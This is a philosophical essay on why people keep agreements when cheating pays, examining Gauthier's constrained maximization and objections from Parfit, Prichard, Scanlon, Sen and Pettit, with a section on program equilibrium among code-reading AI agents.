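His explanation depends on what Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls the Inheritance Principle: if a fully rational agent's dispositions to choose are rational, so are the choices that accord with them. The philosopher Derek Parfit rejects this inference. He considers the theory that each person should do whatever makes her own life go best. On that theory, it may be rational for Ines to become a reliable promise-keeper even though it is irrational for her to keep a particular promise. These judgments are consistent because acquiring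 the disposition and acting on it are separate acts, each with its own consequences.

Parfit uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Someone is about to threaten you, but will do so only if he thinks you can respond rationally to threats. You have a drug that will make you behave at random for a short time. Taking the drug is rational, but that does not make what you do under its influence rational. As Darwall points out, Gauthier can reply that a constrained maximizer follows a principle of choice, while someone acting under the drug's influence does not.

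Threats are a harder case for Gauthier. Suppose Ines becomes disposed to start a ruinous price war with anyone who enters her market, because this should keep rivals out. A rival enters anyway. Starting the war would now only cost her money, and Parfit would call it irrational. Gauthier accepts that carrying out such a threat can be rational if the disposition was. His position is consistent, but it means that his principle justifies spiteful acts as readily as it justifies keeping agreements.

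The principle also needs limits. If an eccentric offers to pay Ines to become disposed, for one afternoon, to give away a crate whenever a bell rings, she should take the money. But when the bell rings she has no reason to give the crate away, since she keeps the payment whatever she does. Gauthier can say that trust is different because her partner ships only if he expects her to ship. But as Sugden explains, Gauthier also wants players who cannot communicate to do their part in whatever they would have agreed to if they had bargained rationally. If the eccentric never makes his offer, the fact that Ines would have accepted it plainly gives her no reason to give away crates. Gauthier has to explain why she is bound by the agreement she would have made with the other players but not by the one she would have made with the eccentric.

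Parfit's objection is more general. Gauthier recommends constrained maximization because it maximizes utility. If maximizing utility is the correct standard for acts, constrained maximization is incorrect whenever the two conflict. If it is not the correct standard, the fact that constrained maximization maximizes utility does not support it. Darwall thinks Gauthier can avoid this dilemma by applying rationality first to a person's character, so that an act is rational because a person of rational character would choose it. Kant's ethics has a similar structure, since it derives right conduct from the good will. But Gauthier still defines rational character by how well it serves the agent's utility. Darwall asks why utility is then the standard for character but not for acts, and Gauthier has no easy answer.

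MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, applies the same point to the moment after the crate arrives. The reasoning that led Ines to acquire the disposition now supports dropping it if she can. Her partner could have foreseen this, so the disposition would have reassured him only if she was unable to drop it. MacIntosh sees two ways this could be so. The first is that the disposition might be a fixed mechanism, like a compulsion or a very strong habit, that makes her ship sound goods whatever she wants at the time. Acquiring the mechanism may have been rational, but the conduct it produces is neither rational nor voluntary, and Gauthier insists that moral conduct is both.

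Or she might change what she wants. MacIntosh prefers this reading, on which Ines comes to care more about cooperating with people who share that concern than about the profit from cheating them. In a single deal after the price rise, the concern has to be worth more than 1.5 points to her, the difference between cheating and mutual cooperation. She then ships sound goods because that is what she most wants to do. But she is no longer constraining herself, because she is maximizing her utility in the ordinary way, with a utility function that now includes this concern.

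On this reading, Gauthier's agent is robust when measured in material payoff and a maximizer when measured in utility, just like a Ruth who dislikes breaking faith. Her cooperation can also outlast the argument that persuaded her. If she really has come to care about fair dealing, she has no reason, given what she now values, to stop caring when the gain from cheating rises permanently, although the same argument would no longer persuade a newcomer to start. The psychological weakness of this reading is that few people can acquire a concern worth 1.5 points by noticing that it would be profitable to have one. MacIntosh allows that those who cannot would have to rely on the mechanism.

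### Resolute choice and rational cooperation

Edward McClennen tries to defend keeping an agreement when cheating would pay without appealing to a mechanism or a new taste for fairness. In his account, a resolute agent adopts a plan and later prefers to carry it out because it is her plan. If Ruth resolved in January to ship sound goods in June, then in June she compares her options as parts of a plan that brought her partner's crate to her door, rather than comparing their outcomes as if she had just come across them. McClennen says that such an agent never acts against her preferences at the time of choice, so he doubts that "constrained" is the right word for her. He thinks her preferences can be rational because they are useful to her, even though they vary with the context, which economists often treat as a defect.

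He also points out that no one can plan to cheat and still be trusted by a partner who can see the plan. Ruth might like to do this, but her choice was always between being a partner who ships and having no partner. That is a good reason to plan to ship. It has less force once her partner's crate is in her warehouse, because she can then cheat him. MacIntosh asks why she should stick to her resolution at that stage if she still prefers more money to less. McClennen would answer that someone who always reopens the question does worse over her life, by her own standards, than someone who does not. A critic who judges acts one at a time will not accept that as a reason for this act, and McClennen's reply amounts to denying that acts should be judged that way.

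Sugden finds a related idea in *Morals by Agreement* itself. He describes two footballers who must choose at the same moment which way to pass and run. If both go left they have a 10 per cent chance of a goal, if both go right they have an 11 per cent chance, and otherwise they have none. Each has a reason to go right only if he knows the other will. But if they ask what *they* should do, the answer is obviously that both should go right. Sugden calls this team reasoning, and he thinks a constrained maximizer reasons in much the same way when she does her part in a joint strategy that she and her partner would have agreed on. But the footballers want the same thing, and once each expects the other to go right, neither is tempted to go left. Ines would still be tempted to cheat after she was sure of her partner, so asking what the two of them should do resolves her doubt only if she already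 has a reason to put that question first.

Gauthier later made that priority part of his theory of rational choice. Hurley, in *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected later essays, describes how Gauthier gave up the idea that an act is rational only if it maximizes the agent's utility. In "Twenty-Five On", his 2013 essay looking back on *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier argues that rational people who interact aim at a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning that no one could do better without someone else doing worse. Two traders who both defect fail this test because each could have had 2 points instead of 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier's revised account of rationality gives these cooperators no motive beyond self-interest.

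Many outcomes are Pareto-optimal, including some very unequal ones, so he adds a rule for choosing among them. A person's proportionate gain is what she gains from cooperating divided by the most she could have gained. The rule, maximin proportionate gain, selects the outcome in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible. In the original game, each trader gets 1 point a round without cooperation. The most Ines could get while her partner still gets 1 is 2.5, so her largest possible gain is 1.5.

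| Arrangement | Ines's average per round | Partner's average per round | Ines's share of possible gain | Partner's share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 2 | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Ines cheats every third round | 2.33 | 1.33 | 89% | 22% |

The rule picks steady cooperation over the lopsided cycle that the folk theorem also allows. In the book, Gauthier had used a rule about concessions that gives the same result here, because each party's concession is the part of the possible gain that she does not get.

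The 2013 account removes the gap between disposition and act, because it treats keeping the agreement as rational in its own right. It also better handles a lasting change in the payoff from cheating. If that payoff permanently becomes 3.5 points, steady cooperation is still the fair and efficient arrangement, and two rational cooperators paired together will keep to it. If it becomes 10, both would do better by taking turns being cheated, so they would agree to do that and keep to the agreed turns. Their cooperation would not survive, however, if there were too few other cooperators.

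The account is less useful against someone like Hobbes's Foole. If Ines asks what she gains by shipping sound goods after her partner has shipped his, she still loses 1.5 points by doing so. Gauthier can correctly tell her that two agents who think as she does will do badly, but she is asking about herself, and her partner has already acted. Gauthier set out to show the sceptic that she should be moral on her own view of rationality, but she would have to give up that view to accept his revision. He seems to have accepted some of this. Hurley reports that Gauthier's last essays compare morality with friendship. Someone who cares only about her own benefit cannot be a true friend, and a true cooperator likewise treats the promise itself as a reason. This moves him closer to critics who say that his original theory gives the wrong reason for keeping faith.

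### Danielson's programs

Human dispositions are hard to observe and harder to set, but a programmer can give a computer program any disposition that can be written in code. Danielson used this in *Artificial Morality* (1992) to test Gauthier's argument with programs that respond to one another's principles. They included conditional cooperators, which cooperate with any program that will cooperate with them, and reciprocal cooperators, which cooperate only when they must do so to get the other program's cooperation. Reciprocal cooperators therefore defect against a program that cooperates with everyone.

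The effect shows up if each kind of program plays one round of the wholesalers' original game against every kind, including its own.

| Points earned by | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Unconditional defector | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
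| Conditional cooperator | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The conditional cooperator and the reciprocal cooperator both beat the unconditional defector, which supports Gauthier's claim that constraint can be advantageous among agents that recognise one another. But the reciprocal cooperator scores highest, and its whole advantage over the conditional cooperator comes from exploiting unconditional cooperators, the only programs that never harm others. Without them, the reciprocal and conditional cooperators score the same.

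So self-interest favours a narrower disposition than the one most people would call moral. A reciprocal cooperator cheats partners who would have cooperated anyway, but not those whose cooperation depends on its own. In the wholesaler example, it would keep its agreement with Ines once she had learned to cooperate conditionally, but it would send spoiled crates to someone who cooperated unconditionally.

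### Programs that read each other's code

McClennen describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player may revise her choice after seeing the other's, until both let their choices stand and a referee carries them out. Neither can cheat without giving the other a chance to respond, so even straightforward maximizers cooperate. Programs can cooperate in a similar way in a single round, without a referee, if each can read the other's source code before it acts.

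In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz used the term "program equilibrium" for an equilibrium in a game where two people each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, trace the simplest solution back to work from the 1980s. Each person submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two programs match, so both cooperate and each person gets 2 points. If one person submits anything else, the other program defects and she gets at most 1 point. Neither person can gain by changing only her own program, so the pair is an equilibrium.

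This proof holds whether cheating a cooperator is worth 3.5 points or 1,000, because the counterpart never cooperates with a program that differs from it. The people who submit the programs can be as calculating as Ines, and they need no long relationship, reputation or court.

The weakness of testing for identical code is that the programs must match exactly. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds run by AI systems. Both would gain from agreeing to give to a shared cause, but each system may contain code for its own local causes. They would then fail the test even though both were willing to cooperate. Each program could instead run the other to see what it does, but if both begin this way, neither ever finishes.

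Caspar Oesterheld found a simple way round this. His program cooperates outright with a probability of 1 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against Oesterheld's program, and copies what the other program does. Two such programs simulate each other, on average to a depth of 100, until one of the simulations cooperates outright. Each program above it then copies that result, so both programs always cooperate. This doesn't require them to have the same code.

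In the wholesalers' original game, suppose someone replaces this program with one that cooperates with probability x. Her opponent will cooperate with probability 0.01 + 0.99x. Cooperating costs her 1 point and her opponent's cooperation is worth 2, so she can expect

1 − x + 2(0.01 + 0.99x) = 1.02 + 0.98x

points. This is largest when x is 1, so she does best to cooperate every time. The result survives the rise in the cheating payoff to 3.5, but unlike the identical-code test it does not survive every rise. Above roughly 4 points, a program that defects at random some of the time earns more than one that always cooperates, because the opponent will sometimes cooperate in a round when it defects. Other researchers have designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will cooperate, which also removes the need for matching code.

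All of these results depend on strict transparency. Each program must see the code that the other will actually run, and nobody can replace that code after the other side has read it. A designer who could show an honest program and then run a dishonest one would be in the same position as Ines once the sound crate is in her warehouse. If the code can't be replaced, MacIntosh's worry about mechanisms becomes much less important. It matters for Gauthier whether a person under a compulsion acts voluntarily, but a designer who wants her program to keep its side of a bargain doesn't need to settle whether it does so freely.

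The proofs also concern the designers' choices, not the programs' reasoning. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the theory assumes rational people pick the programs and leaves open how an AI system could work out for itself that it should cooperate. If the code became unreadable, designers would do better to submit programs that defect. Even with readable code, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, as it does in repeated games.

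DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend the idea to parties with secrets. They imagine two countries in dispute over territory. One could let in inspectors to prove to the other that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point open to a sneak attack. It therefore keeps its secret, and the two may fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid. DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side commit to reveal its information only if the other has committed to use it in an agreed way. They prove that the parties can then reach, in equilibrium, any feasible result, including any efficient one, that gives each at least as much as it could expect if the others did their best to punish it.

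Their proof requires that the parties can verify what they disclose and cannot back out of their commitments, and DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that the systems of the time lacked these abilities. The proof also brings back the selection problem. If two designers commit to incompatible divisions, their programs will punish each other as reliably as they would have cooperated under compatible ones.

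## The view that moral cooperation needs a reason other than advantage

Suppose Gauthier's argument had worked, and Ines accepts that she does better by keeping her agreements even when she could gain by cheating. She ships sound goods, as she should, but she does so because faithful traders prosper, and her partner matters to her only because he helps her prosper. Critics in the Kantian tradition say this is the wrong reason. Some object to her motive, while others deny that her own advantage explains why she ought to ship sound goods, whatever her motive.

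### Kant's shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. Kant supposes that the shopkeeper does this because fair prices are good for trade, and not from a sense of duty or any special fondness for his customers. His conduct agrees with duty but is not done from duty, so Kant concludes that it has no moral worth, meaning that the shopkeeper earns no moral credit for it.

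Kant does not accuse the shopkeeper of doing anything wrong. Clara is in the same position, because she ships sound goods in the expectation of a long relationship, and so was Ines before the price rise. A reductionist can accept this, since he is trying to explain why people cooperate, not how much credit they deserve. Hobbes made a similar distinction when he called someone who keeps covenants out of fear "guiltless" but not "just".

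Kant withholds credit because the shopkeeper's motive led him to the right act only by luck, since honest prices happened to serve his interests. Kant says much the same about people who help others because they enjoy it. He thinks they deserve praise and encouragement, but not the esteem we give to someone who acts from duty. On this view, Ruth would earn no moral credit for staying honest out of affection for her partner, which many readers find too harsh. It is a further question whether credit also depends on what the shopkeeper would have done if honesty had lost him money.

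### Prichard on duty and profit

The Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard was more interested in what makes honest dealing a duty than in the shopkeeper's motive. Hurka (2014), in *Underivative Duty*, argues that Prichard deserves a central place in the history of ethics because he often gave the most forceful statement of views that other philosophers of his period shared. Prichard's *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912) begins with someone who has noticed how much he gives up to meet his obligations and asks why he should keep his engagements when doing so leaves him worse off. Prichard thinks philosophers from Plato to Mill have essentially answered that keeping them will make the person happier.

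He grants that such a reply may change what the person wants. A patient who dislikes a medicine becomes willing to take it once he learns that it will cure him. But the person was asking whether he *ought* to keep his engagements, and proof that they are profitable "only makes us want to keep them". If Gauthier shows Ines that constrained maximizers earn 1.275 points a deal and cheats earn 1.25, he gives her a motive for honesty but does not show that she owes her partner a sound crate. If her debt consisted in the extra 0.025 points, she would have no duty left to resent when the price rose.

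Other philosophers reply that we ought to keep our engagements because something good results, or because keeping them is good in itself. Prichard rejects both answers. Against the first, he argues that when we think we ought to pay a debt, our reason is not that the money will make the creditor comfortable, and that an unjust decision between two people may produce more good than a just one. Against the second, he argues that we call an act good because of its motive. If the motive is the agent's sense that she ought to do it, that sense comes first, so it can't be derived from the act's goodness. If the motive is a kindly desire, the act may be good, but this doesn't make it a duty.

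He himself thinks we recognise obligations directly. Once Ines understands that her partner has sent his crate in reliance on her promise, she can see that she ought to send hers, just as someone who understands what a three-sided figure is can see that it must have three angles. Reasoning helps only by filling in the facts. We may not see why we should give someone a present until we remember that he once did us a kindness, but then we need no further argument. Someone who has begun to doubt an obligation should put herself in the situation again, or at least imagine herself in it.

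The negative half of Prichard's argument is stronger than the positive half. Duty and profit are different, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. The positive half offers nothing to a sceptic like Hobbes's Foole, who looks at the situation and sees no obligation. Prichard replies that people who disagree about an obligation have usually not thought through the facts, or are less morally developed, but people have defended many prejudices as self-evident.

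### What the other person can claim

T. M. Scanlon tries to explain why we should do what is right, which Prichard thought needed no explanation. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon takes up a dilemma from Prichard. If we say we should do it because it is right, we have explained nothing, but if we point to some outside benefit, we have given the wrong kind of reason. Scanlon's solution is that we have reason to live with other people on terms that we could justify to them. He compares this to friendship. Someone can explain her loyalty to a friend by describing what is valuable about being friends, without just repeating that loyalty is good or offering a reward for it.

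Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by every set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. Suppose Ines proposes a principle that lets traders break their promises whenever the price of sound goods rises. Her partner can object that she deliberately gave him an assurance, knowing that he wanted one, and that her principle would let her break it exactly when he needed it. Ines can object that a stricter principle would leave her 1.5 points worse off in this deal. His objection is stronger, because she could have avoided that loss by not promising or by warning him in time.

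His objection would be just as strong if he couldn't retaliate and no other traders ever heard about the spoiled crate. Scanlon's imagined agreement differs from a bargain for mutual advantage mainly in that what a person can insist on depends only on how good his reasons are, not on what he can offer or withhold.

Stephen Darwall, whose criticism of Gauthier concerned the rationality of dispositions, later developed an account of obligation that begins with the right to make demands. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You could tell him that you are in pain and that he can easily stop it, which is a reason to move that a bystander could also point out. If you instead demand that he get off your foot, you claim the authority to hold him to that demand, and his reason to comply then rests on that authority as well as on your pain.

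A promise gives the person who receives it this kind of standing. Ruth's partner can insist on his crate, complain if it is spoiled, or release her from the promise. A competitor who would also profit from her honesty can do none of these things. The power to punish doesn't give anyone this standing either. If a stranger threatens to burn down her warehouse unless she sends him a crate, Ruth has a good reason to send it, but he has no right to it. Someone who explained promises only by the bad consequences of breaking them would find it hard to distinguish her partner's demand from the stranger's.

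Scanlon and Darwall both assume that other people have moral standing, which a contractarian hopes to avoid assuming. Darwall argues that anyone who makes demands of others is committed to granting them the authority to make demands in return. This argument may be effective against a cheat who resents being cheated, but it is less effective against someone who relies on threats and never claims a right to anything.

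### The man in the alley

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses an example to test whether Gauthier can explain why an act is wrong. An egoist who feels like some fun one night finds a homeless man asleep in an alley, beats him up, and gets away with it. Carlsmith assumes that the social agreement protects the man, setting aside the worry that he may have too little to offer to be included in a bargain.

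Gauthier can say that the egoist made a mistake. The homeless man would have insisted on a rule against such beatings, because he cares about his own welfare. The egoist gains more from belonging to the agreement than he loses by following its rules, and the others would exclude him if they knew he was disposed to break them, so his disposition was bad for him. But this makes the beating an error of prudence, like saving too little for retirement. The victim's pain matters in this account only because it helps explain why the egoist lost by hurting him.

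Our reactions to the beating suggest that an appeal to advantage leaves something out. Southwood's point about guilt applies here, since we would expect a guilty egoist to think about the man he hurt, not the bargains he might have missed. We also don't blame imprudent people in the way we blame him. Someone who refuses chemotherapy and relies on a homeopath may harm himself far more than the egoist harmed himself, but we don't respond with the same anger. Carlsmith adds the case of a useful, non-conscious system that "prefers" that nobody take gummy bears into a certain patch of desert. If cooperating with it were advantageous enough, Gauthier would have to say that we had the same type of reason to leave the gummy bears at home as we had not to beat the man.

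Scanlon can give the victim's pain a more direct role, because the pain is the man's objection to any principle that would permit the beating. Some critics think even this is too indirect. They say the beating was wrong because it hurt him, and that principles add nothing to the explanation. Scanlon can reply that pain alone does not make an act wrong, since dentists also cause it, and that we need principles to determine when causing pain is wrong. His explanation still starts from what happened to the man, rather than from what the egoist stood to gain, as Gauthier's does.

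Carlsmith used to think this objection more or less settled the matter, but he no longer does. He sympathizes with subjectivism, the view that what a person has reason to do depends on what that person cares about. Subjectivists usually say morality consists in caring about people like the homeless man for their own sake. Gauthier can agree that anyone who cares about the man has that reason to leave him alone. But the egoist does not care about the man, and most subjectivists have nothing more to say to the egoist. Gauthier at least tries to offer him a reason, and if subjectivism is true, any reason the egoist has must connect with something he already cares about.

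Carlsmith also thinks that morality often does feel like reluctant restraint, as the theory describes it, and he compares the feeling to paying taxes. He takes seriously Gauthier's suggestion that people who benefit from working together, such as the members of an orchestra, come to care about one another. He still rejects the theory as an account of morality, in large part because it offers little protection to people too weak to bargain.

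This defence of Gauthier depends on subjectivism. Prichard and Scanlon would say that the man's pain gives the egoist a reason to stop, whether or not the egoist cares about it. Even a subjectivist should distinguish what would persuade the egoist from what made the beating wrong. The threat of prison might persuade him too, but nobody thinks the beating was wrong because the police might have caught him.

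### The sceptic about motive

Gauthier set out to answer someone who asks why she should be moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anita Superson points out that he leaves two other sceptics unanswered: the amoralist, who denies that there are any moral truths, and the motive sceptic, who thinks acting morally is enough, without moral motives. Ines could become a motive sceptic by accepting everything Gauthier says. She would send sound crates for the rest of her life and regard her partner's claim on her as a useful fiction.

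Gauthier could reply that people who care about fairness are more reliable than people who are fair only because they have worked out that it benefits them, and that others can tell the difference. If so, Ines would have an interest in acquiring moral motives. But this gives her only another self-interested reason, which no longer applies if she can become equally reliable without caring. His suggestion that cooperation leads to concern doesn't help either. If it is right, many people will come to have moral motives, but it doesn't follow that anyone is mistaken to lack them.

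Prichard partly agrees with the motive sceptic. He says that if we pay our bills because we are afraid of the county court, we have done what we ought, though not *as* we ought. He argues that we cannot have a duty to act from a particular motive, because a sense of duty can move us to act but cannot move us to have a certain motive. Ines therefore owes her partner a sound crate, but she does not owe it to him to send it from a sense of duty. Prichard does, however, recognise a general obligation to improve one's character.

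Motives still matter to him when he judges how good an action is. A doctor may look after her patients because she is interested in them or because she thinks she ought to. He counts both as good motives and thinks the best person has both. On this view, an affectionate Ruth deserves some of the credit that Kant refused her. The motive sceptic can be right that she has done everything she owed and still lack something we rightly admire in other people.

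### Sen on sympathy and commitment

The economist Amartya Sen (1977) drew a similar distinction in *Rational Fools*, a criticism of his own field. Sen begins with F. Y. Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Edgeworth thought this was a fair assumption about war and trade, though not true of people in general. Sen objects that even in business, people act from loyalties to family, colleagues or class, which are neither selfish nor concerned with everyone's good.

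Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy, because their suffering lowers your own welfare. If it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Sen calls action based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, since people who are pleased by others' pleasure can serve their own welfare by helping. Commitment breaks the link between a person's choices and her own welfare. Ruth acts from sympathy if she ships the crate to avoid the misery of letting her partner down, and from commitment if she ships it because she promised.

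Sen's readers describe commitment in different ways. *Amartya Sen's commitments* defines it as choosing something that leads to an outcome we do not prefer. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that Sen also includes choices that happen to be best for the person making them, as long as that was not her reason. The test is whether she would have made the same choice if she had expected it to reduce her welfare. On Peacock's reading, commitment depends on the agent's reason, so a committed choice may have any effect on her welfare. Clara could therefore be committed even though honesty is also her most profitable policy.

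Peacock also shows that Sen's remark about egoism applies to fewer people than it seems. Someone can feel sympathy without acting on it, and her action counts as based on sympathy only if she would not have done it without the comfort she expected. Many actions of affectionate people would not meet that condition. Suppose Ruth could cheat her partner and then take a pill that made her forget him. If she only wanted to avoid feeling bad, she should cheat and take the pill. But if she cares about him, the pill is no use to her, because he would still have a crate of spoiled goods, and so her affection is no more egoistic than her promise.

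The distinction also matters for the design of a social contract. Contractarians usually assume that the parties take no interest in one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Donald Hubin's objection that real people, who do care about others, may refuse to comply with the resulting bargain. But Susan Dimock warns that if a bargain takes account of people's fellow feeling, others can exploit them for it. She is especially concerned about women, since many cultures train girls to put other people's welfare first.

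If Ruth counted her partner's points equally with her own, he could exploit her, because she would prefer to cooperate even if he defected. She would keep sending sound crates to a partner who always sent spoiled ones. If she instead acts from commitment to fair agreements, he can't exploit her this way, because a partner who breaks the agreement loses his claim to her crate.

### Whether every choice maximizes utility

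A reductionist can reply that Ruth's commitment is just one of her preferences, so she maximizes her utility by keeping her promise. *Identity Commitment and Morality* (2016), which places Sen between Hume and Kant, notes that such preferences need not be selfish.

We can make the reply precise for a single deal after the price rise. Suppose Ruth dislikes cheating an honest partner as much as losing 2 points.

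| Ruth's choice | Points if partner cooperates | Points if partner defects | Utility if partner cooperates | Utility if partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

Ruth earns more points by defecting whatever her partner does, but she gets more utility by doing whatever he does, whether that is cooperating or defecting. Game theorists call this an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because she needs only enough confidence that her partner will cooperate. With these numbers, she should cooperate if she thinks he is at least two-thirds likely to do so. The reductionist concludes that Ruth never gave up anything she wanted more, and that philosophers who admire her for resisting temptation have misdescribed her situation.

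This is correct as game theory, but it depends on where the 2 points came from. Economists who use revealed preference theory infer people's preferences from their choices. If someone chooses x when she could have had y, they say she prefers x and define her utility so that x gets the higher number. Sen calls this "definitional egoism". Under this definition, anyone who chooses consistently is maximizing her own utility, whether she is a single-minded egoist, a "raving altruist" or a class-conscious militant. Bishop Butler argued against the same move in sermons he published in 1726.

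The theorist can therefore adjust the 2 points to fit whatever Ruth does when the payoff for cheating changes. The original claim that people cooperate because it is to their advantage was interesting because it seemed to predict that they would stop when cooperating no longer benefited them. A reductionist who defends the claim by counting every choice as advantageous has given up that prediction. The term "self-interest" then applies even to someone who ruins herself to keep a promise, so it no longer distinguishes her from Ines.

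The theory still has some empirical content because, as Sen acknowledges, observations could refute it by showing that people choose inconsistently. But such tests are difficult, because someone who picks x one day and y the next may only like variety, or may have changed her mind. Consistent choices also need not be selfish. If Ruth passed such a test, we would know that her choices formed an orderly pattern, but not why they did.

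A more careful reductionist might say that a sense of duty is one desire among others, which happens to be strong in Ruth. Prichard rejected this. He argued that someone who wants revenge may also feel that he ought not to take it, and that the desire and the sense of duty must be distinct because they pull him in opposite directions. This shows less than he thought, because two desires can also conflict. Darwall's account suggests a better reply. If Ruth's partner tells her that he no longer needs the crate, she will stop feeling bound to send it, even though she is as fond of honesty as ever. The strength of her motive depends on what her partner can claim from her, and describing the motive as just another desire leaves that out.

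Sen later made the stronger claim that a committed person may not be pursuing her own goals. Philip Pettit strongly disagrees, and it is hard to see how Ruth could send a crate on purpose without having the goal of sending it. Hans Bernhard Schmid thinks Sen's claim makes sense if the goal belongs to a group, as when two traders share the aim of keeping their exchange going. Ruth does not need to settle this dispute, because even if every goal she acts on is her own, some of those goals may be about other people.

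Near the end of *Rational Fools*, Sen argues that economists expect too much from a single ranking of outcomes when they use it to represent a person's interests, describe her choices and summarize her values. He proposes using several rankings, and then ranking those by how moral they are. We could then say that someone acts on the ranking that serves her own welfare but wishes she acted on another. A single utility function fitted to her choices cannot represent that wish.

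Reductionists can still point out that utility functions are useful for measuring how strong a commitment is and what it would take to overcome it. Sen himself describes choice as a compromise among considerations of which personal welfare may be only one. Reductionists may also be right about how Ruth came to be honest, but her partner would still have a claim on her. Similarly, children learn arithmetic partly because it is useful in business, but that does not make their sums any less correct. Binmore may be right that commitments die out where they are too disadvantageous. But that is a prediction about how people behave, and to defend it, a reductionist has to define "payoff" as something Ruth can lose by keeping her word.

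## The view that the value lies in how an agent would act if circumstances changed

Before the price rise, Ines and Ruth send their partners identical crates. On the view Philip Pettit defends in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Ruth's partner still gets something that Ines's partner does not. If Pettit is right, the difference between the two traders matters to their partners as well as to anyone judging the traders' motives, even in the years when nobody can see it.

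### Thin benefits and rich goods

Pettit pairs goods such as friendship, honesty and respect with simpler benefits. A friend favours you, an honest person tells you the truth, and someone who respects you does not interfere with your choices. People can do any of these things on a given day for almost any reason. But they give you friendship, honesty or respect only if they would also do them across a range of other circumstances, including inconvenient ones. Pettit calls the simpler benefit "thin" and the good that depends on its being provided across that range "rich".

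In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) describes someone who helps a new colleague move into an apartment. The helper might be an opportunist who wants to win favour, a good citizen who thinks colleagues owe each other such help, or a friend. All three give the same help, but only the good citizen and the friend also provide what Pettit calls "surety and reliance". The opportunist would have stayed away if a more useful colleague had been moving on the same day. Someone who would drop you for a better offer is therefore not your friend, even if they do you the same favours as a friend and the better offer never comes.

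Pettit argues that events that never happen can make a difference now because Ruth's disposition is a present fact about her, with a present effect. He compares it to an air-conditioning system that keeps a room within set limits. On a mild day an open window might keep the room just as cool, but the system also ensures that the room would have stayed cool if the day had been hot. The good is also more than the partner's peace of mind. If you learn years later that a colleague was acting as your friend, you learn of a good that you already had. A partner who wrongly believes that Ines is devoted to him may have peace of mind, but she has not given him her fidelity.

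No friend has to help in every possible situation, so Pettit limits the range of circumstances in three ways. Ruth has to send a crate only when something calls for it, such as an order from her partner. She may hold it back if she has stronger reasons not to send it, for example if she needs the cart to take an injured worker to hospital. And the range excludes circumstances in which she would have lost the disposition or could not act on it, such as after a stroke. Within these limits, it does not matter how unlikely a circumstance is, so a price rise that comes once a century tests Ruth's fidelity as much as one that comes every spring.

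Robustness comes in degrees, and Pettit applies the idea to harm as well as help. He thinks breaking a promise is worse if a slight inconvenience would have been enough to make you do it than if only serious trouble would have been. On this view, a trader who would cheat for an extra 0.1 points treats her partner worse than one who would cheat only for an extra 30, even if both actually cheat for 30.

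### Security and luck

Pettit has to explain why people should care as much about remote possibilities as about likely ones. Suppose the price rises in one month out of 50, and Ines ships spoiled stock whenever it does. Ruth never cheats, but her old cart breaks down in one month out of 50 and the goods spoil on the road. Each trader's partner can expect 49 sound crates in 50 months. If the partners cared only about how many sound crates they received, they would have no reason to prefer one trader to the other.

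Pettit thinks they do have a reason, because Ines's failures depend on her will. When the danger is a disease or a broken cart, it makes sense to want it to be less likely. When the danger is another person's free choice, we also want security, meaning that the person would treat us well even if she were tempted not to. Ines's partner gets a sound crate each month because her calculation happened to favour him. Ruth does not treat the price as relevant to whether she keeps her word, so her partner does not depend on luck in the same way. A partner might still sensibly trade with Ines if Ruth's cart broke down often enough. Pettit claims only that he would then lack the security Ruth could have given him.

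Some critics think probability can explain this after all. On their view, Ruth's partner wants as many crates as possible from someone acting in good faith, so all of Ruth's crates count and none of Ines's do. Pettit agrees, because he thinks acting in good faith on any occasion already involves being ready to act the same way under temptation. The disagreement is therefore about whether good faith involves that readiness.

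Critics also doubt that a good disposition makes anyone less vulnerable. A friend can stop being your friend, and people who fall in love risk injuries they could have avoided by staying alone. Pettit replies that he never meant to explain why people should want love. Once someone has made you a promise, it is good for you that she keeps it, even if you were no better off for her having made it. Similarly, once you depend on someone's care, you are safer if she does not calculate each day whether to continue it. This protection need not be permanent or complete.

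Pettit thinks that dispositions are not always enough. He imagines Torvald, in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, giving his wife Nora all the freedom she could want, although the law would let him take it away. However kind he is, she chooses her books and friends only with his permission. Pettit holds that full respect requires both that the law restrain Torvald and that he be disposed to restrain himself. An outside constraint can therefore help make a good such as respect robust, so Pettit's theory does not simply favour character over incentives.

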